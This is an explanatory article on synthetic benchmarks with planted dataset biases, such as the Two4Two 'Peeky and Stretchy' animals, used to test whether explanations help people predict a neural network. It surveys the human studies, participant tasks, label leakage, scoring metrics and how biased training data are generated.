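# Synthetic benchmarks with planted biases for testing whether explanations help people predict a neural network

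## What these benchmarks test and why they use synthetic data

A synthetic benchmark with planted biases tests whether people learn anything about a neural network from explanations of it. An explanation is anything meant to show people how the network reaches its outputs, such as a heatmap, a set of examples or a sentence. The researcher generates artificial data with a known bias, trains a network on it, and asks people what the network relies on or what it will do with a new input. Because the researcher planted the bias, they can check whether people's answers are correct.

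Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, built a case of this kind around two abstract animals, Peeky and Stretchy. Each has four blocks for its spine and four for its legs. Peeky has one pair of legs pulled in towards the middle of the body, and Stretchy has that pair pushed outwards. The researchers trained a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into fixed classes, to tell the two apart. Some of the labelled examples it learned from had legs so close to the dividing line that their position didn't show which animal they were. Among those, Stretchies were more often red and Peekies more often blue, and the network learned to use colour as well as leg position. The benchmark tests whether people who see an explanation of the network can discover this. An explanation that looks good still fails if people come away thinking that the network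 uses only the legs.

A factor is a property of a generated example that the researcher can set independently of the others, such as an animal's colour. A planted bias is a correlation between a factor and the class that the researcher deliberately puts into the training data. The answer key is the researcher's list of which factors the trained network relies on, and the researcher marks participants' answers against it.

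The network first computes a logit, a raw score for a class, which a later step turns into a probability or a decision. With two animals, a single logit is enough. A score far from zero in one direction means a clear Peeky, and a score far from zero in the other means a clear Stretchy. Near zero, the network barely favours either animal. A change of colour can shift the logit without changing the decision, so looking at the logit can reveal influences that can't be seen in the decision alone.

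### Kinds of explanation

In the best-known early test of this sort, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016, *Why Should I Trust You?*) trained a classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, chosen by hand so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Snow was a spurious signal, meaning a feature that goes with the class in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. The classifier then labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. The explanations were attributions, which score the importance of each part of the input and are often drawn as heatmaps. Of 27 graduate students, 12 mentioned snow or background as a possible cue before they saw the attributions, and 25 did afterwards. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3. These shifts are large, but the design was weak because the same students answered the same questions twice about the same ten pictures,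 and no comparison group answered a second time without seeing the attributions.

While a heatmap marks a place in one picture, a concept explanation shows image regions or examples that share a pattern in the network's internal activity. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced a version in which the user picks the concept. To test how much stripes matter to "zebra", the user collects pictures of striped things and some random pictures. A simple classifier then finds the direction in the network's internal activity that separates the two sets. The score is the fraction of zebra pictures whose zebra logit rises when the activity moves slightly in that direction. Later methods look for such patterns automatically, and the viewer must work out what each one means.

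A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of an input that shows what would alter the network's output. For a Peeky, it might be a row of pictures in which the legs move outwards and the blue turns to red as the score changes from Peeky to Stretchy. Example-based explanations show real, unmodified inputs next to the network's outputs. Sixt and colleagues arranged 50 animals in five columns by logit, from "very certain" Peeky to "very certain" Stretchy, and left viewers to compare them. A written rationale is a sentence such as "Stretchy, because the legs point outwards". It is the easiest kind of explanation to read, but the network may not have computed its answer that way.

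### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts ways of evaluating explanations into three levels, from most to least demanding. At the first level, experts do the real task using the explanation, such as doctors diagnosing patients. This tests exactly what the system is for, but it takes a lot of expert time. At the second level, lay people do a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one, such as predicting the network's output for an input or saying what would have to change for the output to be different. These studies cost less, can draw on more participants, and let the researcher control how hard the task is. The third level replaces people with a formal measure of quality, such as how few features an explanation mentions. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this level most appropriate once studies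 with people have validated the measure, though they also allow it for immature methods and where human experiments would be unethical.

The benchmarks described here belong to the middle level. A lay participant who works out that colour affects a Peeky classifier's predictions stands in for an engineer or auditor who works out that a real classifier uses a feature it shouldn't.

Synthetic data are at least as common at the bottom level, and the two uses are easy to confuse. In *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021) generate tables of numbers from known distributions. Because they know the distributions, they can compute exactly how much each feature contributes to an output, which they could only estimate with real data. They then score attribution methods against these exact values, without any participants.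 Such a test can establish that an attribution is correct, but finding out whether anyone learns something from it requires testing people.

Few researchers test their explanations on people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, collected 18,254 papers on explainable AI and found that 128 of them, or 0.7%, included a test of the method on people. The true share is probably higher, because they searched for human testing only in titles and abstracts, using phrases such as "user evaluation" and "user feedback" but not "user study". A survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, which they cite, put the share at one in five. Even that is low for a field that aims to help people understand AI. Many of the 128 tests also asked participants little more than whether the explanation seemed explainable to them, a question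 with no right or wrong answer.

### Two obstacles with photographs

The first problem with running the middle-level test on ordinary photographs is that nobody knows for certain what a network trained on them relies on, so there is no reliable correct answer to compare an explanation with. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) call the correct explanation in such cases "fundamentally ill-defined", because it depends on what the particular network happened to learn. They imagine a tumour detector whose positive training scans all have a small cross at the bottom. If the network learns to rely on the cross, a heatmap that highlights the cross is correct, but a user who expects to see a tumour will call it a bad heatmap.

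*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) describes a study without a known answer for which features the network used. The researchers showed 64 people example photographs with the network's results and asked whether it would detect the cat or horse in a new one. People who also saw heatmaps for the examples were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for the others. The researchers could check these predictions against the network's output. They also asked people which features the network was sensitive to. With heatmaps, 83.9% of the features people named were ones that a heatmap could highlight, such as ears or legs, compared with 54.6% without. The heatmaps changed people's answers, but the researchers could not check whether those answers were correct.

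Planting a known cue in photographs gives researchers a rough ground truth for testing explanations. Kim and colleagues wrote captions into pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, trained four networks with different rates of wrong captions, and then tested the networks on pictures without captions, where a network that depends on captions does badly. For cabs, all four relied on the picture more than the caption, including the one whose training captions had always been correct. The researchers then showed heatmaps to 50 people and had them rate how much the picture and the caption mattered. The ratings put the two in the right order 52% of the time, when chance would give 50%. People were also about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Without the ground truth, the researchers could have mistaken that confidence for evidence that the heatmaps worked.

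The other obstacle is what participants already know. In the study by Alqaraawi and colleagues, people named the leash and the saddle as things the network might use. Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt (2021), in *Two4Two*, took the mentions of riding equipment as a sign that some participants knew more about horses than others. Participants may have got the idea from the explanation or from their own experience with horses. Similarly, in the husky study, 12 of the 27 students suspected the snow or background before they had seen any explanation, quite possibly because a machine learning course had taught them to.

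Randomly assigning people to see the explanation or not partly solves the problem of participants' prior knowledge, because people who know horses well end up in both groups and the average difference between the groups is still informative. But prior knowledge still makes the result noisier and leaves less room for the explanation to improve on good guesses. It may also lead people to interpret a heatmap according to what they already expected. Researchers could use less familiar images, such as medical scans, but then only experts can take part, and experts are hard to recruit.

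### What synthetic data fix and what they cost

An invented animal deals with both obstacles, because nobody has views about how a computer ought to recognise a Stretchy and a few minutes of instruction make everyone equally expert. The generator also lets the researcher render the same animal in blue and in red with the legs, pose and background held fixed, so any change in the logit is due to colour. Photographs don't offer this control, because a photograph of a horse without its saddle usually shows a different horse in a different field.

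However, a pattern can be present in every training example and still matter little to the network, as the cabs show. Researchers therefore can't tell from the data alone what the network relies on. They still have to test it, which synthetic data make possible.

As a compromise between synthetic images and real photographs, Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, pasted objects cut from photographs onto photographed scenes, which let them control which objects appear in which scenes. They built the dataset to test attributions without people, as an inexpensive check before any human study. It works for that purpose, but less well for studies with participants. Schuessler and colleagues point out that a dog placed at random in a bamboo forest may confuse people, which loses the main advantage of using photographs. Sixt and colleagues add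 that the pasted look makes it easy to suspect the background, and that planting more than one bias this way would be difficult.

A fully invented world is less realistic, and Sixt and colleagues concede that "some properties of photorealistic datasets are lost". They tried to keep the properties that make real images hard to explain. For instance, colour and block shape occupy the same pixels, so a heatmap that highlights the body cannot show which of the two mattered. They argue that a method that does poorly here would probably also do poorly on natural images whose features overlap in this way. That seems fair, but it doesn't imply that a method that does well here will do well on chest scans. Participants also have no prior knowledge of an invented world. A radiologist's knowledge of anatomy would be a nuisance in an experiment, but in a hospital it is part of how the explanation gets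 used.

### The alien studies

Before the block animals, researchers had already used an invented world to keep out participants' prior knowledge. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), Narayanan, Chen and colleagues told participants that a machine learning system had studied a group of aliens and worked out what each liked to eat, or which medicine suited it. Participants saw some facts about an alien, a short set of if-then rules, and a recommendation, and said whether the recommendation fitted the rules. Each question involved a new alien, so nothing learned about one helped with the next. A small dictionary defined which foods counted as grains or spices.

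The researchers recruited 600 people and varied the rules. More complicated rules slowed people down but had little effect on accuracy. People also took roughly 12 to 15 seconds longer when the rules defined a new term on its own line than when the rules spelled the idea out wherever it was needed, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, repeated the exercise with 900 recruits and added two tasks, predicting the recommendation and judging whether a changed fact would change the verdict on it. New concepts again added the most time, about 20 seconds compared with 10 for length, and people made more mistakes on questions about a changed fact than on plain prediction. Only 367 of the 900 passed the practice questions and the other checks, so these figures describe people who could already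 follow the rules fairly well.

These studies did not involve a machine learning system. The researchers wrote the rules by hand, and the rules fully described the alien. The studies are therefore good evidence about how people read rules, but no evidence about whether an explanation conveys what a trained network does, because there was no network for the rules to misdescribe. The image benchmarks also use an invented world, but they add a real network.

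### The steps of a benchmark

The researcher first chooses the participants' task, because it determines what the answer key must contain. The key is a list of relevant factors if people must name what the network relies on, or a record of outputs if they must predict them. The researcher then creates data with biases strong enough for a network to learn but faint enough that people do not spot them at a glance. After training the network, the researcher checks which planted biases it learned and corrects the answer key before running the study with people. One group sees the explanation, and another sees the baseline that the explanation must beat, which is usually inputs shown with only the network's outputs. Interpreting the results depends on every earlier choice. If participants do not notice a colour bias, for example, the explanation may have hidden it, or the network may never have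 used colour and the answer key was wrong.

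## Choosing the participant's task and the score

Researchers can ask participants which factors a network relies on, what it will output, or whether they would use it. People can do well at one of these tasks and badly at another, so a finding that an explanation "helps" means little unless the reader knows which task participants did.

### Saying what the network relies on

In bias discovery, participants say which factors affect the network's output. Sixt and colleagues asked about five factors, including leg position, colour and background. Participants marked each one "relevant" or "irrelevant" and justified their choice in a sentence. Lay people can do this after a short tutorial, and the questions are directly about what the researcher planted.

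With a two-way choice, though, guessing gets half the answers right on average. A participant who thinks red animals count towards Peeky, the reverse of the truth, still gets full marks for calling colour relevant. Participants also learn from the list of factors that colour is worth checking, a hint that an auditor of a real network wouldn't get. Open questions remove the hint, but somebody has to mark the answers. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two people sorted 200 written descriptions of a classification rule into correct, incorrect and no answer, and initially disagreed on 27.

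### Predicting the output

In forward simulation, participants predict the network's output for a given input. Simulatability is how well they can do this with the help of explanations. The task is hard for lay people because they have to know which factors matter and how the network weighs them against each other. Sixt and colleagues decided against it for this reason, citing the low accuracy in the cat and horse study by Alqaraawi and colleagues.

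A correct prediction shows that the participant has some rule that works, but it may be the wrong rule. Some participants in Baer and colleagues' study predicted accurately and then described the wrong pattern. The problem would be worse with Peeky and Stretchy because the legs determine most outputs, so someone who never noticed the colour bias would still predict most of them correctly. Forward simulation can detect knowledge of a weak bias only if the researcher picks inputs where that bias changes the output.

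In counterfactual simulation, the participant sees an input with the network's output, then predicts the output for a changed version of that input. For example, they might see the output for a blue Peeky and predict the output for the same animal in red. A correct answer is evidence that they know how this particular change affects the output. Changes like this are easy to make in generated images.

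Good changes to text are harder to make. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes several problems, including that inserting random words produces inputs nobody would write, and that large changes test knowledge the explanation doesn't cover. In an example from earlier work, a language model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea and explains this by comparing their weights. If the follow-up question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, the participant has to guess what weight the model would give for a dollar bill.

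How a question is altered can affect people's accuracy more than whether they see an explanation. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict a language model's yes-or-no answers to altered questions. Without explanations, accuracy ranged from 36% to 82% depending on how the question was altered. Some altered questions were nearly the same as the original, so people could assume the same answer and the explanation could add little. Overall, explanations raised accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%, but average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

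In a more demanding version, which Doshi-Velez and Kim originally proposed, participants edit the input to change the output. In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) gave both kinds of task to 340 lay people who had passed a comprehension test, which another 300 had failed. One network classified wines as high or low quality. People predicted its output correctly 74.8% of the time with a small decision tree in view. When they had to change one attribute of the wine to change the classification, people who had learned from the tree succeeded in only 26.8% of attempts, compared with 43.6% for people who had instead learned a numerical weight for each attribute.

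Editing seems harder, but these percentages exaggerate the gap. A coin flip gets half the predictions right, whereas a random edit is usually much less likely to succeed. And someone who picks the right attribute but changes it slightly too little gets no credit.

The task can also affect whether an explanation appears to work. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), 173 participants guessed a text classifier's outputs for reviews and then edited the reviews to lower its confidence. None of the explanations improved the guesses, but some helped participants lower the confidence. Participants made an average of 7.5 edits per review and saw the classifier's response to each, so they could also learn by trial and error. A control group without explanations could do the same, which makes the benefit for editing more credible.

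### Judging whether a model is fit to deploy

Asking participants whether they would use the model seems closest to the decision that explanations are meant to support. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), participants played a quality tester at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs with the model's predictions and heatmaps, rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale on a five-point scale, and gave a reason. Lay people can easily answer this question, but a good answer is hard to define.

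In pilot studies for the Peeky and Stretchy experiment, participants judged a model fit to deploy even when they knew it was biased. Scoring them on deployment ratings would have made it look as if they had missed the bias. They may have thought the bias was harmless, and it is hard to argue otherwise when the animals are invented. Sixt and colleagues also point out that trust depends on many things that a researcher can't easily control.

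*Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) describes a deployment question with a correct answer. Participants see explanations for two models that perform about equally well, one of which has a known bug, and choose the model they prefer. Choosing the bug-free model suggests that they noticed something wrong with the other, though they may not be able to say what. For a benchmark with planted biases, a deployment question is worth adding only alongside one that tests what people know.

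### The Hase and Bansal study

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) ran a prediction study that several later experiments have built on or challenged. They trained one network to classify movie reviews as positive or negative and another to predict from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Neither network had a planted bias to serve as an answer key.

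They tested five kinds of explanation:

- LIME, the attribution method from the husky study, approximates the network near one input with a simple weighted sum and shows the weights of five words or attributes.
- Anchor gives a rule, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the output will very probably stay the same.
- Decision Boundary shows a series of small edits that ends in a different output.
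- Prototype uses a network that classifies each input by its closest match among a set of learned examples, and shows that match.
- Composite combines all of these.

The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, so they were not quite lay people. Some took part twice. After exclusions, 2,166 predictions from 39 sessions remained.

The forward test had four phases. Participants first studied 16 examples with the true labels and the network's outputs, and then predicted the outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs without looking back at the examples. Next they studied the same 16 examples with explanations. Finally, they predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, participants saw an input with its true label and the network's output, and predicted the output for an altered version of the input. They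 then did this again with an explanation of the original output. Participants had to answer every question in both tests. If they had been able to skip some, a rule that applied to very few inputs could have looked better than it was.

The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after participants saw explanations. The two data columns and the two test columns group the same answers in different ways.

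| Explanation | Movie reviews | Census records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +0.99 | +11.25 | +5.70 | +5.25 |
| Anchor | +1.71 | +5.01 | +0.86 | +5.66 |
| Prototype | +3.68 | +1.68 | −2.64 | +9.53 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.93 | +5.27 | −0.92 | +2.48 |
| Composite | +3.80 | +0.33 | −2.07 | +7.36 |

Only two of these changes are statistically distinguishable from zero: LIME on census records (95% confidence interval roughly 2 to 20 points) and Prototype in the counterfactual test (roughly 1 to 18). Even these may be due to chance, because 20 comparisons at the 5% level would produce one significant result on average if no explanation had any effect. The intervals are also wide, so the study could easily have missed real benefits of the other methods.

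One of the failures shows why an explanation of one output may not help people predict the next. The network had rated a review positive, and Anchor gave the word "bittersweet" as the condition for that rating. In the altered review, "teary" replaced "bittersweet", and the network rated it negative. Anchor's rule no longer applied, so it gave participants no reason to expect either rating. Across all the explanation methods, only 7 of 13 answers were correct.

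Participants also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". They did not reliably predict better when they rated an explanation higher. For movie reviews, accuracy at a rating of 5 differed from accuracy at a rating of 4 by somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 points. Composite explanations were among the best rated but didn't clearly improve predictions.

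Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, dispute Hase and Bansal's claim that any improvement in the second round must come from the explanations. Participants all worked without explanations first and with them second, so by the second round they had also studied the examples twice and had already attempted the same questions. The improvement could therefore come from practice. Colin and colleagues also object to showing participants the true labels, which they consider unnecessary and a possible source of bias. A participant who sees the right answer next to the network's may learn how to classify reviews instead of how the network classifies them.

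The objection about order is more serious, and a new study should avoid the problem by giving each participant only one condition, as Colin and colleagues did. The order of conditions probably didn't distort these results much. Practice should have raised accuracy for every method, but three of the five changes in the forward test are negative.

### When the explanation gives away the answer

Label leakage occurs in a forward simulation when the explanation reveals the network's output, which the participant has to predict. For example, suppose a network classifies an animal as Stretchy and the participant sees the explanation "Stretchy, because the legs point outwards". They can get 100% accuracy by reading the first word of each explanation, even if the reasons given are irrelevant, so they may have learned nothing that they could use on the next animal.

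Heatmaps can also leak the network's prediction, though less obviously. Common attribution methods, including LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM, calculate their scores for one chosen class, usually the one that the network predicted. In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) prove that such scores can hide the evidence against that class, and measure this with models on clinical data. In their hypothetical example, a hospital note says that a patient "denies chest pain". If the explanation leaves out "denies", a patient with a 55% chance of returning to hospital may appear to have an 80% chance. Participants in forward simulation have to guess the predicted class, so a heatmap that shows only the evidence for it pushes them towards the right answer. Jethani and colleagues didn't measure how much this affects people.

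The simplest remedy is to show explanations only while participants are learning and hide them during the test. Hase and Bansal did this in their forward test, and Colin and colleagues did it throughout. Participants must then learn something general enough to apply to a new input. They must also remember it, which some of Hase and Bansal's participants found difficult. Colin and colleagues let people look back at the training examples for this reason. Hiding explanations also means the test misses the benefit of those that help only when shown next to the input they explain, as Hase and Bansal suspect Prototype does. In counterfactual simulation, the explanation can usually stay on the screen because it explains the original output, which participants already know.

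Another remedy is to leave the explanation visible and adjust the score. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, collect three predictions for each item: one from the input alone, one from the explanation alone, and one from both together. If the explanation alone is enough for a correct prediction, the item counts as leaking. For each item $i$, let $c_i(x,e)$ be 1 if the prediction from input and explanation is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let $c_i(x)$ be the same for the input alone. The gain on that item is

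$$g_i = c_i(x,e) - c_i(x).$$

The adjusted score is the average gain on leaking items plus the average gain on non-leaking items, divided by two:

$$\text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\bar g_{\text{leaking}} + \bar g_{\text{non-leaking}}\right).$$

Suppose 90 of 100 items leak. Explanations raise accuracy from 60% to 100% on those 90 and lower it from 60% to 50% on the other 10. The plain gain is 35 points because most of the items leak. The adjusted score gives the two groups equal weight, so it is (40 − 10) / 2 = 15 points.

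The adjustment can reverse a ranking. On a set of commonsense questions, a language model made 92.3% correct predictions when given one system's explanations and 90.1% when given explanations written by people. After the adjustment, the system's explanations scored −1.3 points and the human explanations scored 14.7. When three of the researchers made predictions for 600 items, their item scores correlated only moderately with the language model's (0.29).

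This method has weaknesses for a study with people. It needs three predictions per item, and each participant can make only one of them, because they would remember the item. It also gives half the weight to non-leaking items, however few there are. Hase and colleagues estimate that human explanations leak about 85% of the time in one of their datasets and 97% in the other, so in the second dataset half of the score depends on 3% of the items. Leaking items also still contribute to the score, and in the example above they account for all of the positive score.

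A researcher can also build explanations that carry no information about the class. Baer and colleagues generated wavy lines in which a peak meant one class and a valley meant the other, and a heatmap marked where to look. They placed the peak or valley at random, so its location revealed nothing about the class. The heatmap could stay visible during the test because participants still had to examine the line under the highlighting. The researchers could ensure this because they made the heatmaps themselves, without a trained network. For real networks, Jethani and colleagues propose attributions that favour features that preserve the network's probabilities for all classes at once. This reduces the bias towards the predicted class, but it doesn't guarantee that a heatmap reveals nothing about the output.

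Bias discovery largely avoids the problem. Participants can't tell whether colour is relevant just from knowing that the network called an animal Stretchy, so Sixt and colleagues could safely show the network's prediction next to every image.

### Marking predictions against the network

In a prediction task, the correct answer is whatever the network outputs, even if the network is wrong. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) tested explanations of a bird classifier. A participant who named the right species could still fail to predict the model's mistaken choice, so scoring answers against the true species would have rewarded knowledge of birds instead of correct predictions.

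This rule achieves little unless the test includes enough of the network's mistakes. The classifier for Peeky and Stretchy was right 96.7% of the time, so on an ordinary sample of images, a participant who ignored the network and always named the correct animal would score 96.7%. If the network is wrong on half of the test items, the same strategy scores 50%. Colin and colleagues balanced their examples this way where participants' prior knowledge was a concern. Hase and Bansal used equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs for each class. They also made sure that the output stayed the same for half of the altered inputs, so that always answering "no change" would also score 50%.

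The network's mistakes also help to separate knowledge of the network from knowledge of the task. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) gave a language model the step-by-step reasoning of another model, Llama, and had it predict answers to new questions about the same passage. The reasoning improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 points and of other models' answers by 18.2 points on average. Much of the benefit therefore came from information about the passage, which would help in predicting any competent model. Something similar could happen with human participants, but where the network is wrong, an explanation that teaches only the task will tend to lead them to the wrong prediction.

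For a planted colour bias, the most useful items are animals whose legs weakly suggest one class but which the network assigns to the other because of their colour. Someone who knows only about the legs will get these wrong. However, accuracy on such items doesn't show how well people would predict the network in ordinary use, where these cases are rare.

### Three ways to express the gain

Let $a_0$ be participants' accuracy without explanations and $a_1$ their accuracy with them. The simplest score is the accuracy difference, $a_1 - a_0$.

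Colin and colleagues use a ratio. Their Utility-K is

$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{a_1(K)}{a_0(K)},$$

where $K$ is the number of training examples participants have seen, with explanations in one group and without them in the other. A value of 1 means that explanations made no difference. They measure it after 5, 10 and 15 examples and summarise the results by the area under the curve, scaled so that 1 still means no benefit. For one heatmap method, ratios of 1.39, 1.29 and 1.34 gave an overall Utility of 1.34, which is simply their average. A single number of this kind is convenient, but it can't distinguish an explanation that helps immediately from one that helps only after many examples.

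Mayne and colleagues divide the gain by the largest gain that was possible:

$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{a_1 - a_0}{1 - a_0}.$$

The score is the share of participants' prediction errors that the explanations removed. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative score means that the explanations made people's predictions worse.

If accuracy is 60% without explanations and 70% with them, the difference is 10 points, the ratio is 70/60, or about 1.17, and the normalised gain is 10/40, or a quarter of the errors. If two methods share the same baseline accuracy, all three scores put them in the same order, because each score rises with $a_1$. They can disagree when the baselines differ, for instance because the methods come from different studies or use different test items. In this invented example, each score picks a different winner:

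| Method | Without | With | Difference | Ratio | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 70% | 10 points | 1.17 | 25% |
| B | 80% | 88% | 8 points | 1.10 | 40% |
| C | 50% | 59% | 9 points | 1.18 | 18% |

The ratio favours method C because its baseline accuracy was the lowest. Guessing achieves 50% on a two-way question, so the ratio gives an advantage to a test on which people knew nothing beforehand. The maximum ratio also depends on the baseline. It is 2 for a baseline of 50%, but only 1.25 for a baseline of 80%.

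The normalised gain corrects for the ceiling, but Mayne and colleagues note that it becomes unstable when the baseline is high. At a baseline of 95%, a rise of one percentage point counts as a gain of 20%, and a fall of five points as −100%. In a small study, a few careless answers could cause either change. For most studies the plain difference is the safest main score, provided that the researchers also report both accuracies so that readers can calculate the other scores.

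## Generating training data with chosen biases

After choosing the participants' task, researchers need training data in which something other than the main feature correlates with the class. Schuessler and colleagues published the Two4Two generator in 2021, and Sixt and colleagues used it a year later for Peeky and Stretchy. The name describes the animals' bodies, which have two leg blocks, four spine blocks and two more leg blocks.

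### The animals and their factors

Both animals have one pair of legs that stays extended and another that slides parallel to the spine. A number from 0 to 1 gives the sliding pair's position. At 0.5, that pair is level with the last block of the spine. Lower values make the animal a Peeky, and higher values make it a Stretchy.

The researcher can set these other factors separately:

- animal colour, on a continuous scale from red to blue
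- background colour, also from red to blue
- block shape, from cubes through rounded cubes to spheres
- bending of the spine, by up to 18 degrees either way in the 2022 dataset
- rotation about three axes, including a full turn about one of them
- position of the animal in the picture

Although the rule is simple, rotation and position make the task harder for a network. The legs have no fixed place in the picture, so the network has to find them and compare them with the spine rather than check one patch of pixels.

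### From numbers to pictures

For each image, a piece of code called a sampler draws a random value for every factor. The 3D program Blender then renders the animal from those values, and the library also outputs a mask that separates the animal from the background.

To plant a bias, the researcher changes how the sampler draws one factor and leaves the rest alone. Schuessler and colleagues give an example in a few lines of code, which turn Peekies by a random angle between −45 and 0 degrees and Stretchies by one between 0 and 45. The comment in the code swaps the two animals, which is a good reason to write the answer key from the generated values rather than from a description of them. A bias can also involve a more complicated dependency, such as colour that correlates with class only in animals turned beyond a certain angle.

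The rotation example is fine as a demonstration but would make a poor study, because the direction of rotation identifies the class in every image. A network could classify every image correctly without using the legs.

*two4two Image Dataset Generator*, the documentation for an early version of the library, describes how the researcher first creates a file with the values for every image and then renders the images from it. With this file, the researcher can reproduce a dataset or select all the images with a certain background. The documentation also offers a ready-made set of 300,000 images, with 50,000 for each combination of animal and block type (cubes, spheres or random shapes).

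### Making some animals ambiguous

If leg position always determined the class, a network could classify the animals without using colour. Two4Two therefore lets the two classes overlap. Peekies have leg positions up to 0.52 and Stretchies have leg positions from 0.48. Between those values, both classes are equally likely, and the label depends only on which class the sampler drew. People find it hard to see which way the legs point in this range, and a network that relies on the legs alone can only guess.

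In the 2022 dataset, colour and block shape both depend on the class, but at different legs' positions:

| Legs' position | Class | Animal colour | Block shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.45 | Peeky | Close to an even mix | Mostly cubic |
| 0.45 to 0.48 | Peeky | Bias fades towards an even mix | Even mix |
| 0.48 to 0.52 | Either | Peekies more often blue, Stretchies more often red | Even mix |
| 0.52 to 0.55 | Stretchy | Bias fades towards an even mix | Even mix |
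| 0.55 to 1 | Stretchy | Close to an even mix | Mostly round |

Colour is a predictive bias because it helps classify animals whose legs leave their class ambiguous. Block shape is a non-predictive bias. It correlates with the class only in animals whose legs already identify it, so it doesn't help classify the ambiguous ones. The sampler draws background colour and posture independently of the class.

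The difference can be put exactly. Let $Y$ be the class, $L$ the legs' position and $F$ some other factor that is correlated with the class over the whole dataset. The bias in $F$ is non-predictive if

$$P(Y \mid L, F) = P(Y \mid L)$$

at every legs' position, and predictive if knowing $F$ changes the probability of the class at some of them.

Block shape is "non-predictive" only in the sense that it adds no information once the legs' position is known exactly. Someone who saw only the blocks, with the legs hidden, could still guess the class correctly much of the time. A real network can't read the legs' position exactly, and if it mistakes a position of 0.42 for one of 0.50, cubic blocks are useful evidence that the animal is a Peeky. This may be why the trained network used block shape, though less than colour.

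### What a bias is worth to the network

A short calculation shows how much a network can gain from a predictive bias. Suppose a share $q$ of the images is ambiguous and the legs settle the class in all the others. A network that uses only the legs gets the clear images right and half of the ambiguous ones, so its best possible accuracy is $1 - q/2$. Now suppose that guessing from colour is right for a share $c$ of the ambiguous images. Using colour there raises the best accuracy to $(1 - q) + qc$. The gain is

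$$q(c - 0.5).$$

With $q = 0.10$ and $c = 0.8$, colour raises the best accuracy from 95% to 98%.

The published ranges for the 2022 dataset allow a rough estimate of how many images fall in the ambiguous band. The share is about 8% (0.04/0.52) if each animal's leg positions are spread evenly over its own range, and 4% if the positions are spread evenly from 0 to 1 over both animals together. A network that used only the legs could then reach 96% to 98% accuracy, and even a perfect colour bias would add no more than 2 to 4 percentage points. The actual network's test accuracy was 96.7%, which it could have reached with or without using colour.

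The same quantity also describes how visible the bias is. In the clear images, colour matches the class half the time by chance. Over the whole dataset it therefore matches in a share

$$(1 - q) \times 0.5 + qc = 0.5 + q(c - 0.5).$$

In the example, 53% of all images match, compared with 50% by chance. A person who looks through 50 images can expect 26 or 27 matches instead of 25, but chance alone easily moves the count by three or four. A network that trains on 10,000 images gets 300 more matches than chance would give, which is six times the typical random variation. The network can therefore learn a bias that a person would not notice in a small sample.

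By contrast, suppose block shape matches the class in 80% of the clear images and half of the ambiguous ones. With $q = 0.10$, it matches in 77% of all images, or about 38 out of 50. A person could easily notice that, but it would not help a network that reads the legs perfectly. Sixt and colleagues likewise expected the colour bias to be harder to see than the shape bias, because the colours are more evenly spread over the dataset.

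Some illustrative settings for colour show what changes with $q$ and $c$:

| Ambiguous share $q$ | Colour right, $c$ | Best accuracy, legs only | Best accuracy, legs and colour | Colour matches class, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 80% | 98% | 99.2% | 51.2% |
| 10% | 80% | 95% | 98% | 53% |
| 10% | 100% | 95% | 100% | 55% |
| 30% | 60% | 85% | 88% | 53% |
| 30% | 80% | 85% | 94% | 59% |

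A larger $q$ makes colour more useful to the network, but it also makes more of the animals ambiguous. If $q$ is 30%, a participant who has learned the rule about the legs still can't classify 30% of the animals. A larger $c$ avoids this problem, but anyone who compares a few ambiguous animals will see the pattern. If $c$ is 100%, for example, all the ambiguous Peekies are blue.

Two settings with the same gain in accuracy may not be equally easy to learn. Training usually reduces cross-entropy, a penalty that is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability, rather than maximising accuracy directly. Using colour raises accuracy by three points both with $q = 0.10$ and $c = 0.8$ and with $q = 0.30$ and $c = 0.6$, but it lowers the best possible average penalty by 0.019 in the first setting and only 0.006 in the second. A researcher who wants the network to learn a bias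 should therefore prefer a strong correlation in a few images to a weak one in many.

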